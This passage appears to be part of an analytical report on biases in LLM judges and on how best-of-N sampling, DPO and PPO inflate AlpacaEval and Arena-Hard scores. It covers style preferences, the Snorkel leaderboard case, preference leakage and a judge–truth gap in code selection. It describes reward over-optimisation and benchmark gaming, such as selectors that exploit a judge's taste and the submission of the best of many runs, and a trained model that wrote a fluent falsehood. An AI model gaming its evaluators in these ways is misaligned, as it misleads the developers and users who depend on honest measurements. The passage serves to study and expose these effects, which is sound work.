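A model's style score predicted its overall score almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that style decided the overall score, because a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also rate its style highly. Correctness scores also correlated strongly with overall scores, so the models that the judge rated higher on style were mostly the ones it considered more accurate.

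A further experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and damaged all of them in one way at a time. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured what percentage of its score the model lost.

- Repetitive, bland wording cost 8%.
- One important factual error in each answer cost 13%.
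- Compressing each answer as far as possible cost 63%.
- An obnoxious, sarcastic tone cost 96%.

Adding an error to every answer would thus have lowered a model's score from 50 to 43.5, while making the tone sarcastic would have lowered it to 2. The percentages don't measure the weight the judge gives to tone in general compared with accuracy, because a sarcastic rewrite changes the whole answer, while an error changes one fact and a small model like GPT-4o-mini may miss it. The result for errors is still worrying, since many people would consider an answer useless if one important fact were reversed.

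The result for short answers matters most for best-of-N sampling because candidates vary in length. The model that shortened the answers was told to keep every factual claim, yet the score fell by almost two thirds. A selector with similar preferences would often reject a short answer that contained everything a longer one did. Feuer and colleagues ran these tests on Arena-Hard-Auto, so the exact figures may not apply to AlpacaEval's simpler prompts.

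### Measurements on newer judges

The judges in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges between April and June 2025. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in markdown (plain-text symbols that software turns into headings, bold text and lists) and in ordinary prose. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown and 0 means no preference. Other pairs compared a short answer with one almost three times as long, in which the added text was mostly filler.

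| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown. Their preferences for length varied more, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer despite its strong preference for markdown. The order of the answers made almost no difference, although it had a large effect on some older judges.

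GPT-4o was close to neutral on both features, so the choice of judge could change how much a developer gains from selecting formatted answers. This matters for AlpacaEval because OpenAI has retired the benchmark's judge and some researchers already use GPT-4o instead. The five models in the table are more than a year old, and newer judges may behave differently.

Tone also affects verdicts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred answers that praised the question or agreed eagerly with the user about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. The judges also chose vague answers more often than people did, which is harder to excuse because that test used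 mostly technical questions about language processing.

Citations are a less obvious case, because they can add information as well as make an answer look authoritative. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions with the verdicts of four open models. After adjusting for differences in length and content, they found that when the variety of sources an answer cited increased by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. The researchers could look up the sources, while the models saw only the citations. A 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, summarised in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), found that fake references can sway people too.

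The four judges differed on other features. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, but had no significant effect with Gemma 3 or Qwen3. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favored longer answers, while Skywork-Critic didn't. If a developer used Skywork-Critic to select answers for an evaluation judged by Qwen3, the selected answers might not be as long as those Qwen3 rewards.

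### Can a preference for formatting be justified?

Headings help readers find the part they need, and numbered steps are often easier to follow than a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate in the stripping test as unbiased, which assumes that formatting does not help the reader. If formatting helps even slightly, a good judge should choose the formatted version whenever the words are the same.

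Readability could justify GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold text, but it can't explain why the judge favours the other features about as often. Exclamation marks don't make text clearer, though links can be useful in themselves. If the judge were rewarding readability, lists should have made the most difference, and emojis and the word "Sure" the least. Instead, lists had the lowest win rate of the six features, while emojis and affirmative openings were nearly level with bold text.

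Human votes allow a more direct check, at least for bold text and lists. Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the markdown and prose pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%. Soumik concludes that the other four judges' preference is bias and not a response to better readability. This conclusion rests on only 60 verdicts from two people, one of whom ran the study. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true human rate could be as high as 70%.

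Bharadwaj and colleagues collected better human data, with three votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred a list to the same points in prose 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred the list as well, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest figure for the five features tested. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

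The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one tested markdown in general and the other tested only lists. Majority voting also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each person has a 67% chance of choosing the list, a majority of three will choose it 75% of the time.

Judges' preference for markdown also varies with the type of question. In Soumik's data, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematical and factual questions, but had no preference in creative writing. The other judges also preferred markdown less in creative writing than in most other areas. The figures are rough, with only ten questions per topic, but they are what one would expect if the judges were responding partly to how useful the formatting is.

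Even a rate close to 100% doesn't show that a judge gives formatting too much weight. One model can apply the same slight preference to every pair, while people differ, which moves their average towards 50%. A better test would pair a well-formatted but worse answer with a plain but better one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines its "beauty" bias as a preference for attractive formatting even when the content is wrong. The shadow question is a small example of such a pair, although the difference in quality is slight and open to dispute.

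Part of the preference for bold text and lists is therefore probably legitimate. The case for preferring flattery, emojis and exclamation marks is much weaker. A developer who wants better formatting could ask the model for headings and lists in the prompt, which takes much less compute than generating sixteen answers.

### How best-of-N sampling changes formatting

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of selection in an appendix. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The prompts were AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback. Four reward models then selected from these answers.

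The researchers had trained these reward models to differ in how much they favoured bold text and lists. For the least biased one, they removed every training example that contained these features. In the stripping test, it chose the bold version 57.5% of the time and the version with a list 51% of the time. For the others, they added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the feature. When such pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. The most biased reward model was trained on extra pairs for both features, and chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

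With all four reward models, bold text and lists became more common in the selected answers as the number of candidates grew. With the most biased model, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% for a single candidate to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increase occurred even with the reward model trained without bold text or lists. That model's slight preference for bold text may explain part of the increase, but formatted answers may also have had other qualities it rewarded, such as more detail.

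These increases are modest for a selection from 256 candidates. If bold text were equally common among the candidates for every prompt, nearly every prompt would have many bold candidates, and a selector that put bold text first would choose one almost every time. Under the same assumption, and with normally distributed scores, a bonus for bold text of about 0.13 standard deviations would be enough to produce the rise from 42.8% to 51.9%. The reward model chose bold text in 83% of pairs when nothing else differed, but among ordinary candidates other differences usually decided the result.

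The increase may also be modest because Llama uses bold text in almost every answer to some prompts and almost no answers to others. Selection can't change much in either case, however large the bonus is. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the formatting varied between candidates for the same prompt, so we can't tell from their results which of the two explanations is right.

The experiment didn't measure the selected answers' win rate with AlpacaEval's judge or the quality of their content, so those answers may have been better as well as more heavily formatted. Nine more answers per hundred prompts contained bold text, which would add at most roughly nine points to the win rate if bold turned a certain loss into a certain win each time. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since the judge also considers the rest of the answer.

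### Larger changes under preference training

Training with the same reward model changed the formatting far more. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. They trained it with each of three methods on the same 60,000 prompts. Ordinary DPO went through all the prompts in one round. Iterative DPO split them into three rounds, with the updated model writing new answers for each. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, also had the model write new answers throughout training.

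| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

Iterative DPO raised the share of answers with bold text by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for best-of-N sampling. The two experiments used different starting models, and the model used for best-of-N sampling already wrote bold text in over 40% of its answers, so comparing odds is fairer. Iterative DPO more than tripled the odds that an answer would contain a list, while best-of-N sampling with 256 candidates raised them by about a third.

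Unlike best-of-N sampling, iterative DPO and PPO update the model repeatedly, and each update makes the favoured features more common in its next answers. The effect therefore builds up during training, which probably explains why both methods led to much more bold text than a single round of DPO.

The length-controlled win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, while accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose by only 3.6 points. Results for another model in the same paper suggest that bold text isn't necessary for a win rate this high, though other formatting may have contributed. The developers of OpenRLHF, a training toolkit, had trained the same starting model with PPO and a different reward model. The resulting model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.4%, slightly above iterative DPO's, with bold text in only 7.9% of its answers.

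## How much best-of-N has raised AlpacaEval scores

In published tests, best-of-N sampling has raised AlpacaEval win rates by 2.5 to 15 percentage points. These tests all date from 2023 or 2024 and used models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Later results for AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard are hard to find, so it is unclear how much best-of-N would raise a current model's score.

### Gains with three selectors

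*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from the open model UltraLM-13B and scored them with their own reward model, UltraRM. On version 1 of AlpacaEval, a single answer won 76.53% of the time, the better of two 84.64%, and the best of sixteen 91.54%. Selecting from sixteen answers put UltraLM above ChatGPT (89.4%) and just below the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat (92.7%), a model five times its size.

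More than half of the 15-point gain came from the second candidate. The result shows that UltraRM's scores predict GPT-4's preferences, which is less impressive given that UltraRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings. Cui and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the scores reflect an answer's overall quality.

*Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) used a selector trained without any scores from GPT-4. With 32 candidates per prompt, WizardLM-13B-V1.2's win rate rose from 89.17% to 92.48% on version 1 and from 12.03% to 15.90% on version 2. The two gains are similar both in points and in odds (wins divided by losses). WizardLM's odds rose by 49% on version 1 and 38% on version 2, whereas UltraLM's more than tripled.

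The other results all use PairRM, the small reward model that compares two answers at a time. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SPPO, a method that trains a model over three rounds on its own answers and PairRM's ratings of them. They also used PairRM to pick the best of sixteen answers from their trained models, from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was their starting point, and from a model that Snorkel AI had built from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model card for UCLA-AGI's *Mistral7B-PairRM-SPPO* adds figures for a variant of SPPO that estimated preferences from three samples per prompt instead of five.

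In the table, each cell with an arrow shows the figure for a single answer, followed by the figure for the selected answer. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Selector | N | Version | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLM-13B | UltraRM | 2 | 1 | 76.53 → 84.64 | – | – |
| UltraLM-13B | UltraRM | 16 | 1 | 76.53 → 91.54 | – | – |
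| WizardLM-13B-V1.2 | Self-Judge | 32 | 1 | 89.17 → 92.48 | – | – |
| WizardLM-13B-V1.2 | Self-Judge | 32 | 2 | 12.03 → 15.90 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 16 | 2 | 14.72 → 17.94 | 17.11 → 22.45 | 1,676 → 1,529 |
| Snorkel's model | PairRM | 16 | 2 | 30.22 → 34.86 | 26.39 → 29.97 | 2,736 → 2,616 |
| SPPO, round 1 | PairRM | 16 | 2 | 23.51 → 27.77 | 24.79 → 28.71 | 1,855 → 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 2 | PairRM | 16 | 2 | 27.62 → 32.12 | 26.89 → 31.23 | 2,019 → 2,035 |
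| SPPO, round 3 | PairRM | 16 | 2 | 31.02 → 34.94 | 28.53 → 32.13 | 2,163 → 2,174 |
| SPPO, variant | PairRM | 16 | 2 | 32.14 → 34.67 | 30.46 → 32.90 | 2,114 → 2,112 |

With PairRM, the odds of winning rose by 12 to 27%, far less than with UltraRM. The stronger baseline in version 2 can't explain all of the gap, since WizardLM's odds rose by similar proportions on both versions. UltraRM is also about thirty times larger than PairRM, UltraLM was an older model whose answers may have varied more, and GPT-4 had rated part of UltraRM's training data. Because these differences occurred together, it isn't possible to tell from the results which mattered most.

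Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimise PairRM's score, because selecting responses with PairRM still raised scores after training. But the length-controlled gain from selection fell from 5.3 points before training to 3.6 after three rounds. It was smallest, at 2.4 points, for the variant that UCLA-AGI warns may overfit PairRM. Training may have already captured some of the gain available from PairRM selection, although the raw gains don't show the same decline.

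### Length does not explain the PairRM gains

All six models that used PairRM improved their length-controlled win rate. The selected answers were not meaningfully longer than ordinary ones. The largest average increase was 46 characters, and the average fell by 147 characters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 120 for Snorkel's model.

This is surprising, because Wu and colleagues believe that PairRM favours longer answers. They also trained a model with another method, IPO, and its answers grew to 2,760 characters. PairRM preferred the IPO model to the final SPPO model, while GPT-4 had the opposite preference.

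PairRM's input limit may be the explanation. According to the model card from LLM-Blender, the project that developed it, PairRM accepts at most 412 tokens per candidate. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 1,650 characters, well short of a typical answer from Snorkel's model. Text beyond that point can't improve an answer's score. Random sampling also occasionally produces a long, rambling answer, which almost any selector would reject.

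Ruling out length still leaves formatting and tone, and none of the results in the table separates these from content.

### The Snorkel case

In January 2024, Snorkel AI, a company that helps businesses adapt language models, entered a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 as a demonstration. Its engineers had the model write five answers to each of 20,000 prompts, ranked them with PairRM, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. They repeated this three times. The resulting model scored 30.22%, and choosing the best of sixteen answers with PairRM raised that to 34.86%.

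The selected version ranked second and the single-answer version third. GPT-4 Turbo was first, but it was also the judge and the baseline, so its score was 50% by construction. Snorkel AI reports in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) that its lead over the next-best competitor was more than seven points and that the lead lasted more than a month.

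Selection accounted for 4.64 of those points. If the lead was as large as the company says, the single-answer version was also ahead of every outside competitor except GPT-4 Turbo. Selection therefore widened the lead but probably didn't improve Snorkel's rank. Training contributed much more, raising the win rate by 15.5 points from the original Mistral model's 14.72%.

Snorkel AI noticed that AlpacaEval's judge favoured longer answers. The company's own reward model did too, which encouraged its model to write longer answers during training. Snorkel AI asked the benchmark's maintainers on GitHub to adjust scores for length. After they did, its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and by 9 April 2024 its entry was in 12th place. The company attributes most of the fall to the new scoring and the rest to newer, better models.

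Most of the gain from best-of-N sampling remained after the correction for length. Selection raised the uncorrected score by 4.64 points and the corrected score by 3.58 points, from 26.39% for the single-answer version. The difference of about one point between the two gains is small enough to be chance.

The extra length came from training. Snorkel's model wrote answers 63% longer than the original Mistral model's, and best-of-N selection then made them slightly shorter. The versions with and without selection both lost points under the length correction because they used the same model, which wrote long answers.

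Higher scores for other entries under length control also explain a large part of the drop in rank. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a raw win rate of 22.1% and a length-controlled win rate of 35.3%. Claude 3 Opus rises from 29.1% to 40.5%. Both are below Snorkel's selected entry on raw win rate but above it on length-controlled win rate.

Training doubled the raw AlpacaEval score of Snorkel's single-answer model, but that score was a poor guide to the model's general ability. Its results on other tests were mixed. Wu and colleagues measured it at 20.7% on Arena-Hard, up from 12.6% for the original model. Its MT-Bench grade barely changed, from 7.51 to 7.58, and its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 41.9% to 36.8%.

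### What to compare the selected score with

The size of a gain depends on the single-answer score it is measured from. UltraLM scored 76.53% when sampled at a temperature of 1, the setting that made the candidates vary, and 80.7% on the official leaderboard. The best of sixteen gained 15.0 points over the first score and 10.8 over the second. The smaller gain is more relevant to a developer choosing between one careful answer and the best of sixteen.

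*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling at a temperature of 1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. Greedy decoding did better on most benchmarks. AlpacaEval was the exception, and six of seven models scored higher there with sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, had a length-controlled win rate of 29.2% with sampling and 26.8% with greedy decoding.

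Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why AlpacaEval is an exception. About half of its prompts ask for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's involve writing or debugging code, where one bad token can ruin an answer. AlpacaEval's prompts are also easier. But the advantage of sampling was half a point or less for three of the six models, so it is safer to say that sampling doesn't lower AlpacaEval scores than that it raises them.

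This makes AlpacaEval unusually favourable to best-of-N sampling, which needs varied candidates. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% with greedy decoding but only 31.8% on average with sampling, so best-of-N has to make up about 27 points before it improves on greedy decoding. On AlpacaEval, sampling usually scores level with greedy decoding or slightly higher, even before selection.

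Song and colleagues ran AlpacaEval sixteen times for each model, and for most models the standard deviation between runs was about one point. The smallest gain in the table, 2.4 points, could therefore be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to have produced gains for all six models that used PairRM.

A developer could exploit this variation without any selector by running the whole benchmark sixteen times and submitting the highest-scoring run. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that would add about 1.6 points on average, much less than PairRM added to similar models by choosing among responses to each prompt. But for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose standard deviation was 2.5 points, it would add more than four points, about as much as PairRM did.

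### Did selection make small models as good as GPT-4 Turbo?

Song and colleagues also report that small models with best-of-N sampling can match or beat GPT-4 Turbo on benchmarks with correct answers, which do not include AlpacaEval. They generated many answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and selected from them using either off-the-shelf reward models (ArmoRM and FsfairX) or an "oracle" that always picks the best candidate.

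With the oracle, the small model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the oracle requires the correct answers in advance. Its accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct, so it measures what the model can produce rather than what a user could obtain. Reward models are a more realistic test. With one of them choosing among only eight candidates, Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, but reward models generally remained far behind the oracle.

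AlpacaEval has no oracle of this kind. The nearest equivalent is to select responses with the judge itself, but if a small model matched GPT-4 Turbo that way, the result would not mean the same thing as matching it on GSM8K.

### Selectors that learned from GPT-4

Cui and colleagues turned GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset into pairs of better and worse answers, mixed them with three sets of human preferences, and trained UltraRM to give the better answer in each pair a higher score. If GPT-4 tended to give higher ratings to answers with, say, a confident tone, UltraRM could lower its training error by scoring those answers higher too. UltraRM then chose among UltraLM's answers, and GPT-4 judged the chosen ones on AlpacaEval.

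PairRM has a similar but less obvious link to GPT-4. The training datasets listed on LLM-Blender's *PairRM-hf* page include UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, although LLM-Blender describes all six datasets as human preferences. UltraFeedback can supply 340,025 pairs, compared with 118,263 from the Anthropic dataset and 92,858 from OpenAI's summarisation dataset, which are also on the list. Unless the developers used only part of UltraFeedback, GPT-4's ratings probably made up a large share of PairRM's training data.

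A preference shared by the selector and the judge can inflate a benchmark score. Suppose two selectors recognise quality equally well, and each one's scores have a variance of 4, of which quality accounts for 1. In the first selector, a style preference that the judge shares accounts for another 1, and the selector's own error accounts for the remaining 2. In the second, the selector's own error accounts for all of the remaining 3. By the covariance rule for jointly normal scores, choosing the best of sixteen answers with either selector raises quality by 0.88. The judge's score rises by 1.77 with the first selector and by 0.88 with the second, so the benchmark gain is twice as large with the first even though the answers are equally good.

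The best argument for these selectors is that GPT-4's preferences mostly resemble people's. Cui and colleagues asked three people to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the three agreed with the majority of the others. A version of UltraRM trained only on GPT-4's ratings predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time across four datasets, compared with 71.0% for the full version. In one test set, PairRM agreed with the human verdicts 59.1% of the time, close to GPT-4's 61.9%.

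A selector like this surely picks up some real quality, but agreement with people doesn't show how much, because people too tend to choose longer and better-formatted answers.

Cui and colleagues also had Claude 3 Sonnet, which comes from a different company than GPT-4, judge some of the comparisons involving their own models. On the AlpacaEval pairs in that sample, their models' win rate was 78.5% with human judges, 83.9% with GPT-4 and 95.1% with Claude. If a preference peculiar to GPT-4 had been the main reason for the high scores, Claude should have given lower ones. Both models gave higher win rates than the human judges did, which suggests that language models from different companies can share a bias. These figures are approximate because the sample included at most 100 AlpacaEval pairs.

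Ye and Ng partly test whether a link to GPT-4 is necessary. To create training data for their selector, they had an open model grade its own answers from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. They adjusted the grades according to how close each answer was in meaning to the reference, then trained the selector to predict them without seeing a reference. When they used their selectors to rank 95 models from AlpacaEval, the ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.63 with GPT-4's, meaning that the two rankings put about four in five pairs of models in the same order.

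So a selector can improve an AlpacaEval score without having learned from GPT-4's ratings, though it can still share some of GPT-4's preferences. The open model's grading prompt listed depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, which may favour longer answers. Ye and Ng also used GPT-3.5 Turbo responses when fine-tuning a model of their own. If those responses also served as references, the selector may have learned to prefer answers that resemble an OpenAI model's.

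WizardLM's gain was much smaller than UltraLM's, even though WizardLM had twice as many candidates. This could be because UltraRM's link to GPT-4 inflated UltraLM's score, or because UltraRM was the better reward model. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give both kinds of selector the same candidates after checking that they predict human judgements equally well.

### Preference leakage

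The same problem can arise when developers train a model on answers from the judge or a related model. Tatsu Lab has long cautioned on its leaderboard page that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. Ai2's *Camels in a changing climate* warns that the research institute's own Tulu 2 models may have inflated scores for this reason. The largest DPO-trained Tulu 2 model was therefore also tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers, and it received the same rating as a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

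*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect directly. It defines preference leakage as a rise in a model's score because the judge is related to the model that wrote the scored model's training data. The judge and the model that wrote the data may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions with no earlier instruction training so that no other model's style would interfere. The three large models then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

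To measure the bias, write WR(*i*, *j*) for the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of model *i*, and AVG(*i*, *j*) for the mean of WR(*i*, *i*) and WR(*i*, *j*). The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

The score is 20% if each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, and zero if the two judges agree about both students.

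| Judges and data sources | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen | Arena-Hard, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 18.6% | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 18.4% | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | 2.3% | −1.5% | 1.0% |

If two students are otherwise evenly matched, a score of about 18% on AlpacaEval means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of roughly 59% and the other student 41%. This gap is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

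Every large score in the table involves Gemini. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs in most pairs, but the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that those judges are unbiased, because the measure only detects differences between judges. If both judges rate the same style highly, each will favour both students equally and the bias will cancel out.

Leakage increased with the share of a student's training data that came from the related model. It was strongest on subjective questions and in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features that recur in the data, such as format.

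The experiment didn't involve best-of-N sampling, and selection probably has a weaker effect than training. A student trained on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers can adopt GPT-4o's format in everything it writes, while a selector trained on GPT-4's ratings can only choose among answers the model would have written anyway. The two effects can add up, as they may have for Snorkel's model, because PairRM ranked the answers used to train it and then chose which of its answers Snorkel submitted.

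## Whether the selected answers are better in content

Selecting answers with a judge raises the judge's score whether or not the content improves. Testing for improvement requires comparing the selected answers with ordinary ones, using a check that played no part in the selection. If the developer builds the check into the selector, for example by discarding answers that a fact-checking model rejects, selection will also favour answers that this model wrongly accepts, so its verdicts will no longer be good evidence of better content.

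A hidden check can still mislead if it shares the selector's biases. In the earlier worked example, where candidates varied twice as much in bias as in quality, choosing the best of sixteen raised quality by 0.79. A second judge that gave the same bias half as much weight would show a gain of 2.37, three times the real gain. So the check's result should also not depend on length or style. Unit tests for a program meet that condition. Human raters are still partly influenced by length and style, although their opinion of an answer matters more than a judge's.

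### Human raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, crowd workers compared best-of-N answers with baseline answers to the same 805 instructions that AlpacaEval uses. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, collected crowd workers' preferences between pairs of its answers to 10,000 other instructions, and trained a reward model on those preferences. They then used the reward model to select the best-of-N answers to the test instructions. They also ran the whole process with simulated preferences from GPT-4 and two other OpenAI models.

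| Source of preferences and verdicts | Win rate, single answer | Win rate, selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated judges | 36.7% | 45.0% |
| Human raters | 44.3% | 50.7% |

The human gain of 6.4 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. (One table in the paper labels the selected answers as the best of 1,024. Another gives the human result as the best of 16, which fits the researchers' remark that about sixteen candidates worked best.)

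People also preferred the selected answers, so a quirk of GPT-4 can't explain the gain. Their preference is weaker evidence about content, because the raters came from the same pool of crowd workers whose preferences had trained the reward model. These workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time, and that taste would have affected both the selection and the final verdict. The best-of-16 answers averaged 565 characters, about twice the 278 of single answers.

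Length alone could account for the gain. If people choose the longer answer 62% of the time, replacing an answer shorter than the baseline's with one longer than the baseline's raises the chance of winning by 24 percentage points. Selection would have to do this on about 27% of the prompts to produce the whole 6.4-point gain, which is plausible when the average length doubles. The 62% figure includes the effect of anything that comes with length, such as useful detail, so the content may still have improved.

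The raters also had little time to check facts. Their guidelines mentioned accuracy, along with helpfulness, natural language and personal taste, but the researchers expected each comparison to take no more than a minute. The same raters gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%. The researchers think ChatGPT scored lower because they had told it to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. When asked who made Berlin, the PPO model wrote a fluent history of the city that falsely called Otto von Bismarck its mayor. Before PPO training, the model had answered in one sentence that the German people made it, which is unhelpful but doesn't contain that error. The researchers say it isn't clear whether methods like PPO and best-of-N sampling improved the answers' faithfulness or knowledge.

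*AlpacaFarm* also found over-optimisation under human raters. As the training methods and best-of-N sampling raised the reward model's score, the human win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts, the win rate kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. The researchers traced most of the difference to inconsistent labels. When they randomly reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences before training the reward model, the decline returned. A developer who trains a selector on GPT-4's consistent preferences and evaluates with GPT-4 may therefore see no drop in win rate to reveal over-optimisation.

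### Programs checked by unit tests

Zhou ran a cleaner test with 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote sixteen programs for each problem. The same model then judged each program, given the problem and the program, and either accepted it as correct or rejected it. Zhou ran every program against unit tests that the judge never saw.

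With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of programs and 27% passed the unit tests. When the judge selected from sixteen, it accepted about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed. The judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, therefore grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 66.9).

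Part of that growth would occur even if the judge accepted programs at random. The judge only accepted or rejected, and the procedure picked at random among the accepted programs. A judge that accepted a random 47% of programs would almost always accept at least one of sixteen, so the acceptance rate for selected programs would rise to nearly 100%. The flat pass rate is better evidence against the judge.

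This result is surprising because the judge had some ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. In a separate audit with the same model and problems, it accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. About 46% of accepted programs were correct, compared with 30% of all programs. The likely explanation is that most of the correct programs were for easy problems, which the model usually solved anyway. A judge can seem accurate across a whole benchmark because it recognises correct answers to easy problems, yet still be poor at choosing between several attempts at the same problem.

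Zhou then had other judges rate the same 1,920 programs. Some judges rated them twice, once with strict instructions and once with lenient ones. The table gives the gap after selecting from sixteen programs, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Judge | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (also wrote the programs) | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
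| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

A negative gap means that the judge accepted fewer selected programs than were correct. In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under strict instructions, but 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones under more balanced instructions. The programs and their test results were identical under both sets of instructions, so the size of the gap partly reflects how readily a judge accepts programs. AlpacaEval is less exposed to this problem because its judge compares two answers, and any leniency would apply to both.

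Checking answers with a second model from another company gives limited protection against errors. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted the same wrong program 16.4% of the time, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

Zhou repeated the best-of-16 test on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with exact numerical answers. Ministral 3 8B judged its own solutions, and the gap reached 0.348. But the model ran out of space on 21% of its attempts, and 31.9% had no readable final answer. Among the 300 complete and readable attempts, the gap for single answers was still 0.143, and it remained positive when Zhou treated every unusable attempt as a rejection. These checks confirm that the judge accepts too many single answers, but they don't confirm the larger gap after selection, so the code experiment is the stronger evidence.

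### Making the judge answer first

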